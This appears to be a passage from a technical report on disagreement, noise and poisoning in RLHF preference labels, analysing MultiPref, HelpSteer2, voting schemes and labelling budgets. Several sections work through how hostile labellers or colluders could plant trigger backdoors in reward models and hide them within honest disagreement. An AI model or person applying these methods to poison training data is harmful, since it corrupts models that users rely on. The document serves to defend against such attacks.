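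Software estimates of label error vary much more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an error-finding tool called Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 39% of samples in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP, another human-labelled set, but under 4% in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. If 39% of Anthropic's labels were wrong, two labellers would agree only about 52% of the time under the simple model above, well below the measured 63%. The method treats each response separately, so it may count a poor response that beat a worse one as a mistake. These percentages are better read as a measure of how hard the labels are to predict.

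### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to study whether disagreement in preference data is mostly error. MultiPref has about 10,000 items with four labels each, from 189 people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 items with three to five labels each, from roughly 1,000 people who scored both responses from 1 to 5. The public versions had contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's makers had dropped the items with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels.

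An item counts as *diverging* if labellers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref items and 15% of all HelpSteer2 items, at least one labeller considered one response significantly better while at least one other considered the opposite response significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of these items and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories under four classes. Three of them independently classified 50 more items from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. An item can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

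| Class | Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt can mean more than one thing | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
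| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in a minority of the disagreements. More than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, where a sensible person could choose either response. For example, one labeller prefers the 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces and another prefers the 53-word one. In the terms used earlier, these labels are idiosyncratic, not careless. More labels on the item would show how opinion divides but wouldn't reveal a correct answer.

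This seems to conflict with the students' failure to reproduce their own choices, since people with firm preferences about length should apply them whenever they are asked. Probably both findings are true, and many people have a mild preference about length that the format of the question or their mood that day can override.

### Reward models score contested items like agreed ones

A reward model's scores could in principle reflect such a split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one response to another by 60 to 40, the preferred response should score about 0.4 higher, and if they split evenly, the two scores should be equal. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens on items the model hasn't seen. They trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B either on the majority label for each item or on every individual label. They also tested two larger published reward models,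 Skywork and Nemotron.

The study used AUROC to test whether small leads indicated contested items. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen contested item as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen agreed item. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
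| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Skywork (27B) | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron (70B) | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Predicts a mean and a spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicts the split of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Every model that gives a response a single score did slightly worse than guessing at distinguishing contested items from agreed ones. Training on every label made the model less confident even on agreed MultiPref items, where its average probability for the favoured response dropped from 0.79 to 0.67, and it still couldn't distinguish those items from contested ones. A different kind of single-score model, which predicts the 1-to-5 ratings directly, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed HelpSteer2 items and 1.34 apart on the most sharply contested ones.

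A likely reason is that reward models learn what labellers prefer on average. Labellers as a group tend to favour longer responses, so the reward model scores length highly, even on items where labellers disagree about whether longer is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model as much for a response that only some labellers prefer as for one they all prefer.

The last two rows of the table show that the labels contained some of the missing information. The first model gives each response an average score and a spread, and learns from how labellers split on each item. The second predicts how likely labellers are to give each rating from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both extremes are likely. Both did better than guessing, and the first lost no accuracy, but they are still weak detectors. They also need several labels on at least some items, which InstructGPT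 and Anthropic's early project mostly didn't collect.

Language models used as judges, which now supply many preference labels, also often pick a winner when human labellers disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner on 73.1% of items where labellers agreed and 73.8% where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 64.6% and 57.3%, though the rate was 65.0% on the items that divided labellers most sharply. When labellers disagreed over whether to refuse a request, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing people with such a judge would make the labels look more consistent by imposing one side's view.

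### A margin for items people agree on

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, studied the same weakness by looking at how prompts differ. Some prompts, such as a question about the best season, have several right answers, unlike a question about the capital of France. The team took 150 items from six datasets and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They then compared the averaged guesses with the predictions of a widely downloaded reward model from the Open Assistant project.

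The correlation was 0.802 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on the 106 with several. On prompts from datasets the model hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.694 and 0.251. Whether the two responses were paraphrases of each other made almost no difference (0.631 against 0.640), although the researchers had expected that to matter too.

Their remedy changes the loss so that the reward model has to separate the responses further when people would agree. For each training item they sampled ten choices from Llama 3 70B and computed a margin

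m = |votes for a − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Suppose the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.27. A margin of 1 cancels the lead, raising the loss to 0.69 and the gradient's magnitude to 0.50. Giving agreed items larger margins therefore makes training widen their score gaps more than those of contested items.

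The correlation on prompts with several answers rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and from 0.251 to 0.384 on unfamiliar datasets, but it barely changed on prompts with one answer. The gains and the test were both small, and the target was three people's guesses about public opinion rather than a poll. The votes are also a weak point, because ten samples from one language model lack the independence of ten people, and language-model judges are often decisive where people are split. Padmakumar and colleagues say that real labels from several people would be the gold standard, and that they used synthetic ones because relabelling existing datasets costs too much. Redundant labelling would supply those real labels, in addition to the modest gain in accuracy from a three-person vote.

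### What random noise does

Random errors have a simple effect. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, and people would otherwise choose response a with probability p, the share of labels for a becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), or ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The measured preference shrinks towards 50% but stays on the same side as long as ε, the fraction of labels flipped, is below one half. With 25% of labels flipped, half the signal is left, and measuring it with the same precision takes about four times as many labels. With 45% flipped, a tenth is left, and it takes about a hundred times as many. Moderate noise should therefore do little harm when data is plentiful, but performance should drop steeply as ε approaches one half.

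In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, so they could set the error rate exactly. Up to 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%.

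In tests, uniform random flips, flips that mostly hit close calls, and errors from an imprecise reward model did similar damage at the same overall rate. Dropping the least confident labels often helped, but a stronger KL penalty didn't. If the conversion from agreement to error is about right, published agreement rates of 63% to 73% imply 16% to 25% noise in human labels, a range where damage grows slowly as noise increases.

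Reward models also degrade gradually as labels get noisier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, after some training labels were replaced with random ones. Accuracy was 84.3% with none replaced, 80.4% with a quarter, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels flips only about a quarter. Scores on safety questions held up well until every label was random, which suggests that those preferences are clearer.

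The earlier *AlpacaFarm* experiments are less reassuring. Dubois and colleagues wanted cheap simulated labellers that behaved like people, so they built 13 from different language models and prompts and flipped 25% of the resulting labels. They then optimised a 7B model increasingly hard against reward models trained on different sets of labels. With real human labels, quality rose and then fell, the same over-optimisation seen in OpenAI's summarisation experiments. This also happened with the noisy simulated labels, but quality kept improving with labels from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt. Over-optimisation was strongest when the labels came from varied labellers and some were flipped, but it seemed to appear with the flips alone.

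Human judges preferred the model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels to a reference model 43% of the time, no better than the 44% it started with. GPT-4's consistent labels raised this to 50%. So 25% noise did far more harm here than in Google's later tests, perhaps because there were only 10,000 prompts to learn from and PPO optimized heavily against an imprecise reward model. Noise doesn't fully explain the results, because real human labels gave the best result, 55%, despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's.

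Reinforcement learning does not tolerate noisy labels in every setting. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong annotations when models are trained on checkable answers, such as solutions to maths problems. Error rates of 20–30% already caused measurable harm.

### When errors depend on the item

Real labelling mistakes are more common on some kinds of item than others. Long or technical responses are harder to compare. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of an emotional question, on which people who value comfort may consistently choose differently from people who want advice. If errors are concentrated on one kind of item, correct labels on other items do little to offset them.

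Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated this by making the probability of a flip depend on features of the responses, such as length. Items whose flip probability exceeded a threshold always received the wrong label. They trained Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, with ordinary DPO on two datasets and tested how well it ranked unaltered pairs. They also measured a win rate by having a language model compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

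| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | HH Golden: accuracy | HH Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with unusually clear differences between responses, flipping 10% of labels left ranking accuracy above 93% but made the model's answers worse than before training. A developer who checked only the accuracy would have thought the training had worked. On UltraFeedback, the win rate varied between 56% and 67% with no clear trend, so the damage differs a lot between datasets. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test with random flips, but a loss of 53 points from 10% noise is far larger than any in Gao and colleagues' random-noise experiments.

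Their remedy uses each item's features to estimate the probability that its label was flipped, then discounts the label by that estimate. If the estimate passes 50%, training favours the response the labeller rejected. On HH Golden, this kept accuracy at 98% or more at every noise level. The test favoured the remedy, though, because the simulated flips depended on features from the same list that the remedy uses. A real developer wouldn't know which features to watch, and reversing "probable errors" could suppress a minority's consistent view.

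### Does disagreement hide poison or protect against it?

Item-dependent errors look a lot like poisoning, because an attacker who reverses labels whenever a trigger word appears also makes consistent errors on one recognisable kind of item. Ordinary disagreement makes such an attacker harder to spot.

A labeller with a 4% share of the 42,500 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's experiment would supply 1,700 labels. The 212 poisoned labels that corrupted the reward model would be an eighth of that work. On a balanced two-way choice, reversing a fraction f of the labels lowers the labeller's agreement rate with honest colleagues by f × κ. This labeller's rate would therefore drop to about 67% if honest people agree 73% of the time, or to about 60% if they agree 63% of the time. Distinguishing those drops from chance at two standard errors takes about 240 shared items in the first case and 880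 in the second. The real numbers would be higher, because honest labellers also differ in how often they agree with others.

The arithmetic treats all items alike. When one response is clearly dangerous and the other safe, honest people will mostly agree, and a reversed label is easy to spot. But honest labellers in MultiPref often disagreed about refusals, so an attacker who favours compliance in borderline cases looks much like a labeller with permissive views. The same problem affects software that filters out inconsistent labels, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could fail if adversarial labels match the patterns in clean data.

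Researchers could measure how well honest disagreement hides poisoned labels by planting known ones in a dataset like MultiPref, some on items where the honest labels are unanimous and some where they split. People or programs that don't know which labels are planted would then try to find them. If disagreement hides poisoned labels, they should miss more of them on the split items and need more shared items to identify the attacker.

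Rando and Tramèr conjecture that RLHF is harder to poison because it tolerates honest disagreement. The noise experiments show that it tolerates random errors, but this tolerance is unlikely to extend to poisoned labels, because random errors mostly cancel out while poisoned labels all push the model in the same direction. Gao and colleagues' DPO models tolerated random flips of 45% of labels, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues needed only about 4% triggered items, chosen at random, to plant a backdoor through DPO.

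The conjecture also fits poorly with where the resistance appeared. The reward model is the part trained on conflicting labels, and it was compromised at 0.5%. The extra resistance appeared during PPO, which doesn't use the labels.

Noise in the honest labels should help the attacker when honest and poisoned labels compete directly. Ten honest labels with no errors can outvote nine poisoned ones. If a quarter of the honest labels are wrong, they split 7.5 to 2.5 on average, and five poisoned labels are enough for a tie. When the attacker uses a private trigger, honest and poisoned labels don't compete, so this noise hardly matters.

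The conjecture may hold in a weaker form. Developers who expect noisy labels train cautiously, with few passes over the data and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the experiments described earlier, longer training and weaker penalties both made poisoning easier. In that case, the caution protects the model rather than the noise, and a developer with more consistent labels could be just as cautious.

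A direct test would compare datasets that differ only in honest disagreement. MultiPref has four labels per item, so researchers could make two versions of it, one using the majority's choice and the other using the choice of a single labeller picked at random. They would add the same triggered items to both, train with the same settings, and record how much poison it takes to corrupt first the reward model and then the language model. If Rando and Tramèr are right, the single-labeller version should need more poison because it is noisier. They list higher-quality data among the conditions in which their attack still needs testing.

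## How many labellers to put on each item

When an item has one label, the person who gave it decides what the reward model learns from that item. If three people label it and the majority wins, a hostile labeller (someone who gives poisoned labels) can decide the label only if another labeller is also hostile or makes an honest mistake. However, the same budget then covers a third as many items. Many researchers think labelling more items is a better use of the budget, and their case is fairly strong as long as no labeller is hostile.

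### Voting when honest labellers always agree

Suppose a fraction f of all labels comes from hostile labellers who want the same wrong answers. The project assigns items at random, and honest labellers always choose the right response. The hostile labellers win a three-label item if they supply exactly two of the labels, which has probability 3f²(1 − f), or all three, which has probability f³. The share of items they win is therefore

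3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 3f² − 2f³.

With five labels they need at least three.

| Hostile share of labels | Items won, one label each | Items won, three labels each | Items won, five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

To win 5% of items, the attackers need 13.5% of the labels with three per item and about 19% with five. On a project where 300 people share the work equally, that means about 40 or 57 attackers, compared with 15 when each item gets one label. The formula describes a group with a shared aim. Under these assumptions, a lone attacker would never win an item, because they can't label the same item twice.

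The protection shrinks quickly as f grows and disappears at 50%. Above 50%, extra labels help the attackers. In *Get Another Label?*, an early study of repeated labelling, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) derive the same voting formula for honest mistakes and point out that voting makes labels worse when each one is more likely to be wrong than right. A group that can steer its members towards the same items could pass 50% on those items with only a small share of the whole project.

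### Voting when honest labellers make mistakes

Honest labellers agree on only about 63% to 73% of items in the best-known projects, so an attacker will often find an honest mistake to side with. Let p be the probability that an honest label is right. If hostile labels are always wrong, a randomly chosen label is right with probability

s = (1 − f)p.

The attackers have lowered the accuracy of single labels by fp. A vote of three is right with probability

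V(s) = 3s² − 2s³,

and the slope of V is 6s(1 − s). For a small hostile share, the vote therefore loses about fp × 6p(1 − p). In other words, voting multiplies the damage by roughly 6p(1 − p).

That factor is below 1 only if p is above 0.79. Two honest labellers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is two thirds at that point. So voting dampens the effect of a few hostile votes only if honest labellers agree more than two thirds of the time. Below that rate it amplifies the effect, because inaccurate labellers often split two to one, and changing a single label then changes the result.

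| Honest accuracy p | Honest agreement | One label: accuracy without and with 5% hostile labels | Points lost | Three labels: accuracy without and with 5% hostile labels | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 63% | 75.5%, 71.7% | 3.8 | 84.9%, 80.5% | 4.4 |
| 84% | 73% | 84.0%, 79.8% | 4.2 | 93.1%, 89.4% | 3.7 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.0%, 90.2% | 4.8 | 99.3%, 97.3% | 1.9 |

At 63% agreement, the attackers do slightly more damage to three-label votes than to single labels. The votes are still more accurate, at 80.5% under attack compared with 75.5% for single labels with no attack. But a developer who uses voting for protection should also try to raise agreement among honest labellers, for instance by asking narrower questions.

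These figures assume that every item has a right answer, that honest labellers are equally accurate on all items, and that they err independently. But real items vary in difficulty. If honest labellers were always right on half the items and guessed on the other half, p would average 75%, but a vote would be no more accurate than a single label on either half. A few hostile votes would have almost no effect on the easy items, but voting would amplify their effect by 50% on the hard ones. This is encouraging for items where one response is plainly dangerous, but less so for borderline refusals.

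Labellers also differ in skill. Sheng and colleagues compare a vote of three unequal labellers with the best of them working alone. With accuracies of 69%, 80% and 91%, their formula gives the vote an accuracy of 90.3%, slightly below the best labeller's. Anyone interested only in accuracy would therefore use the best labeller alone, which would give that person complete control of the items.

OpenAI's summarisation project provides a rough check on the voting formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, where enough items overlapped, a single labeller matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time and the most common label of three matched it 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so their choices were imperfect too. Allowing for that, the formula predicts about 78% for the vote of three. The actual figure was slightly lower,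 as expected if some comparisons are hard for everyone, though the difference may be chance.

Despite that gain, the team mostly collected one label per item so that it could label more items. Its other experiments also supported keeping more data rather than cleaning it. Excluding workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and keeping labels that workers had marked as low-confidence worked better than dropping them.

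### More items or more labels per item

Researchers have argued for almost two decades, mostly outside RLHF, about whether to relabel existing items or label new ones. Sheng and colleagues took 12 small datasets, simulated labellers who made random mistakes, and trained decision trees on the resulting labels. They found that either choice could be better. On one dataset, with labels right 60% of the time and 100 items already collected, relabelling those items helped more than labelling new ones. With labels right 80% of the time and 50 items collected, labelling new items helped more.

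The best number of labels per item also depends on how much the item costs to obtain. When an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per item beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Later work mostly fits this pattern. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of noise to the labels on images of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling existing images gained a greater advantage over labelling new ones. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) proved that when labellers are accurate enough, labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly. Their algorithm also estimates each labeller's accuracy without any repeated labels.

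The clearest evidence for single labels on language tasks comes from *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021), which used real labels from several people per item. With a fixed budget of 12,000 labels, it compared 12,000 items with one label each against 4,000 items with three each, across four tasks and three models. Single labels gave better results every time, but the margins were small. Averaged over the models, the scores were 81.5 against 80.4 for detecting offensive language, and 58.7 against 56.9 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

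Part of the reason may be that a majority vote discards information. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this for a simple classifier trained on n items with m labels each. If the classifier's assumptions about how people choose are correct and it trains on every label, the variance of its estimate falls roughly as 1/(nm), so a repeat label reduces variance about as much as a label on a new item. If it trains on majority votes, the variance falls roughly as 1/(n√m). For the same total number of labels, three-label voting would have about √3, or 1.7, times the variance of single labels, though this is only a rough guide because the rates describe large m.

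Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of three labellers will favour it 65% of the time, and its score lead in a Bradley–Terry model grows from 0.41 to 0.61.

If the classifier's assumptions are wrong, for example because labellers differ in how carefully they choose, training on every label gains almost nothing from extra labels on the same item, while majority voting still improves at its slower rate. This probably applies to reward models to some extent, because the Bradley–Terry model treats all labellers as alike.

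A stronger claim for single labels concerns test data. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, ask how to spend a labelling budget when the goal is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Choosing between two reward models is a problem of this kind. Suppose the better one is right on a fraction ε more items, and each label is right with probability q. The better model's expected lead is then (2q − 1)ε per test item. A vote of three multiplies that lead by

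1 + 2q(1 − q),

which is never more than 1.5. But with a third as many items, the lead has to grow by √3, about 1.73, to stand out as clearly from chance.

Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label per item is best for any sufficiently large budget. They also computed exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and one label per item was best in all of them. They still recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small initial sample, to check that the instructions make sense and the labellers suit the task.

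More data does not always help, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Adding checked pairs helped steadily, and 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The checking combined a little human labelling with a lot of automatic labelling, so the result supports verifying data, but not necessarily buying three labels for every item.

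For ordinary preference data, collecting one label per item is probably slightly better than collecting several. Unlabelled items are cheap because a language model writes the responses, and published agreement rates suggest that single labels are right often enough. But none of these experiments compared reward models trained each way on the same labelling budget. Researchers could do that with MultiPref by training one model on one label for each of 9,000 items and another on three labels for each of 3,000.

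### What a hostile labeller changes

The case for single labels still holds if sabotage is scattered over random items. If honest labels are right 84% of the time and 5% of labels are hostile, average accuracy falls to about 80%. This affects the reward model in the same way as slightly careless labelling, and labelling more items still compensates for it.

Dorner and Hardt's argument for collecting one label per item fails when an attacker supplies both an item and its only label, as in Rando and Tramèr's trigger attack. The proof assumes that labels are better than chance and that their errors don't favour the worse classifier. On items containing the attacker's trigger, every label is wrong and favours a backdoored reward model. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary prompts, so the trigger items could decide which model scores higher. If a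 developer tested models on data from the same source, the backdoored model could win, and collecting more of that data would make this result more certain. Dorner and Hardt note that when errors favour the worse classifier, aggregating several labels per item can change the result from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right.

Having other people also label the attacker's items changes the outcome considerably. If the attacker gives one of three labels and honest labellers give the other two, the majority vote is right only if both honest labels are right, which has probability p². With five labels, at least three of the four honest ones must be right.

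| Honest accuracy p | Attacker's items labelled correctly: one label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 0% | 57% | 75% |
| 84% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 95% | 0% | 90% | 99% |

Rando and Tramèr corrupted their reward model with 212 triggered items. If two honest labellers with 84% accuracy also labelled each of those items, they would outvote the attacker on about 150 and the attacker would win about 62. The reward model would then be trained on more labels favouring the safe response than the harmful one, and the backdoor should fail. Nobody has run this experiment, but it would be easy to add to the original one.

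Voting gives better protection here than training on every label. If one of an item's three labellers is an attacker and the other two are honest with accuracy p, the fraction of labels favouring the right response averages 2p/3. At 84% accuracy that is 56%, whereas a majority vote picks the right response 71% of the time. At 75.5% accuracy the label average is barely over half. Voting suppresses a lone dissenter, whether that person is an attacker or someone with an unusual but sincere view, so it also loses information about honest opinion.

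The calculation assumes that the other labellers see the attacker's exact prompt, including the trigger, and that none of them is the attacker's ally. If 5% of labels are hostile and the project chooses the other two labellers at random, at least one of them will be hostile on just under 10% of the attacker's items.

### Which items should get extra labels

Developers can vary the number of labels per item. The table compares several ways to divide 100,000 labels among items, assuming that honest people agree 73% of the time. The last column gives the chance that an item written by an attacker gets the right label if the other labellers are honest.

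| Design | Items covered | Attacker's item gets the right label |
|---|---|---|
| One label each | 100,000 | 0% |
| Three labels each | 33,300 | 71% |
| Two labels each, and a third if they disagree | 44,000 | 71% |
| Three labels on a random 10%, one on the rest | 83,300 | 7% |
| Three labels on safety items (10% of the total), one on the rest | 83,300 | 71% on safety items, 0% elsewhere |

Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same majority as always asking for three, because a third label can't overturn two that match. At 73% agreement, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per item, about a quarter fewer than three. Dorner and Hardt mention this design as one that might make multiple labels competitive with single ones, although it is harder to analyse. It also takes some administration, because the third labeller must receive the item later without knowing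 that it is a tie-breaker.

More elaborate stopping rules can save more labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops collecting labels for an item once confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations with 15,000 labels and ten labellers, the method covered about 50% more items when labellers were accurate and about 23% more when they were less reliable.

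Extra labels can easily go to the wrong items, though. Sheng and colleagues tried sending them to whichever items had the most mixed labels. That worked briefly and then did worse than treating all items equally, because a few contested items kept getting the new labels while items whose labellers had all made the same mistake got no more. A better method combined the uncertainty left by the existing labels, given how few there were, with a trained model's uncertainty about the item. With labels right 60% of the time, it raised average accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when extra labels were spread evenly. Choosing the items with the most mixed labels would work even less well for preference data, since people may stay divided on a contested item however many of them label it.

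A developer with only one label per item can catch honest mistakes inexpensively by looking for items where the label disagrees with a model. Chen and colleagues bought single labels for 10,000 items, trained a model on them, and used the remaining 2,000 labels in their budget to relabel the 1,000 items that the model fitted worst. This method scored 81.6 on the offensive-language task and 59.1 on the sentence task, slightly better than 12,000 single labels and close to the best automatic clean-up method.

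Comparing labels with the reward model's predictions could miss poisoned ones. Once the model has learned to prefer the harmful response when a trigger word appears, the poisoned labels match its predictions and no longer look suspicious. One remedy would be to check each person's labels with a model trained only on other people's. A model that had never seen the trigger would score the safe response higher, so the attacker's labels would stand out. This needs several training runs, and it could fail if two attackers used the same trigger, because the model used to check one attacker would have been trained on the other's labels.

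A random overlap set helps to compare labellers but offers little direct protection, because 90% of an attacker's items still have only their own label. If 100 people share the work equally and a tenth of the items get three labels, each person has about 250 shared items. When honest labellers agree 73% of the time, that is about enough to notice someone who poisons an eighth of their work, which takes 240 shared items. When they agree only 63% of the time, it takes 880, so 250 is far too few. The set should be random and unannounced, or an attacker can label the shared items honestly and poison the rest.

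Giving extra labels to safety items costs the same and blocks more of the attack that Rando and Tramèr studied. Honest people are also likely to agree when one response is plainly harmful, so votes on these items should be more reliable than average. The developer needs to identify these items without relying on the attacker's label, for example by using a program that checks both responses for dangerous content. Extra labels on safety items wouldn't protect against attacks that promote a product or favour long answers, because no response looks unsafe. A developer with a limited budget should probably also give extra labels to a random set of items, so that labellers can't tell which of their non-safety items someone else will check.

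Smaller projects may be able to afford several labellers on every item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took a labeller between ten seconds and five minutes. At those rates, two extra labels on each of the 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data would cost between $8,500 and $59,500. Labels cost more when they come from specialists or when the responses are long or technical.

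### Redundancy in published datasets

Published papers often leave out how many people labelled each item. *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (2021), a survey of machine-learning papers, found 45 that had collected their own human labels. Eight used one labeller per item, six used two or three, and the other 31 didn't give enough information to tell.

MultiPref has unusually many labels per item for a preference dataset. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Mixing the two groups makes it harder for attackers recruited through one channel to form a majority, but four labels can split evenly. *ResponseRank* trained on one randomly chosen label per pair to simulate typical RLHF data collection.

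HelpSteer2 has three to five labels per pair, and its original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues note. Dropping contested items makes sense if disagreement means that an item is ambiguous, but a hostile labeller who can't outvote two honest colleagues could still create enough disagreement to get the item removed. If 5% of labels are hostile and each item has three, about 14% of items have at least one hostile label. An attacker could use this to reduce the number of refusals of some kind in the training data. Collecting another label on contested items instead of dropping them would avoid the problem, but it would cost more.

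*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing AI judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. Three annotators independently reviewed each recorded run, and if they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together and decided. An attacker would need to control all three labels on a run to set a false label without triggering that review. If 5% of labels were hostile and honest annotators never erred, attackers could do this on about 0.01% of items, whereas under majority voting they could set a false label on 0.73%.

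The procedure took roughly 800 hours of human work for 1,019 finished items, or about 47 minutes each. It would be harder to apply to ordinary preferences, because at 73% agreement about 40% of items would go to the two senior reviewers, who would then control most of the contested items.

Sun and colleagues also built a harder test of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. The best AI judge scored below 70% on it, and the average judge scored 52%. A developer who replaces some human labellers with AI judges should therefore expect the AI judges to help least on items where humans disagree.

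Sun and colleagues took this care only with the test set. They labelled their training set of about 100,000 judgements without any new human annotation, reasoning that only test items must each be trustworthy on their own. That is reasonable for random errors, which mostly cancel out over a large training set, but not for poisoned labels.

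## Keeping the labels independent

The voting calculations in the previous section assumed that honest labellers make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, three labels can be little more reliable than one.

A formula from survey statistics measures the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between two labellers' errors. It is 0 when one person's mistakes give no clue to the other's, and 1 when both are always wrong on the same items. If a single label's error has variance v, the average error of k labels has variance

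v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For n independent labels the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent labels that carry the same information:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three labels with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5. Adding more labels helps less and less, because n can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Worth of three labels | Worth of five | Worth of ten | Upper limit |
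|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose three labellers all make the same choice for some shared reason on a random half of the items, and choose independently on the other half. If each is right 84% of the time on both halves, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A majority vote is then right 88.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% if all their errors were independent, which halves the benefit of voting.

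The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of labellers, which can hide a small group that acts together. Five people among 100 form 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so even perfect correlation among them would raise the average by just 0.002. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem with AI judges. When errors were concentrated in a small group, the average correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable.

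### Five colluders among a hundred labellers

Suppose 100 labellers share the work equally, three different people label each item, and five of the 100 have agreed to give the same answers. There are 161,700 possible groups of three. Of these, 10 × 95 = 950 contain two colluders and one honest labeller, and 10 contain three colluders. If the project assigns items at random, the colluders have a majority on 960 / 161,700, or about 0.6%, of items.

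If they can choose their items, they control many more of them. They supply 5% of the labels, or 0.15 labels per item. By always putting exactly two of their labels on the same item, they control 0.15 / 2, or 7.5%, of all items. On a project with 33,300 items, that is about 2,500 items instead of 200.

| Colluders among 100 labellers | Items controlled under random assignment | Items controlled if they choose |
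|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 15% |
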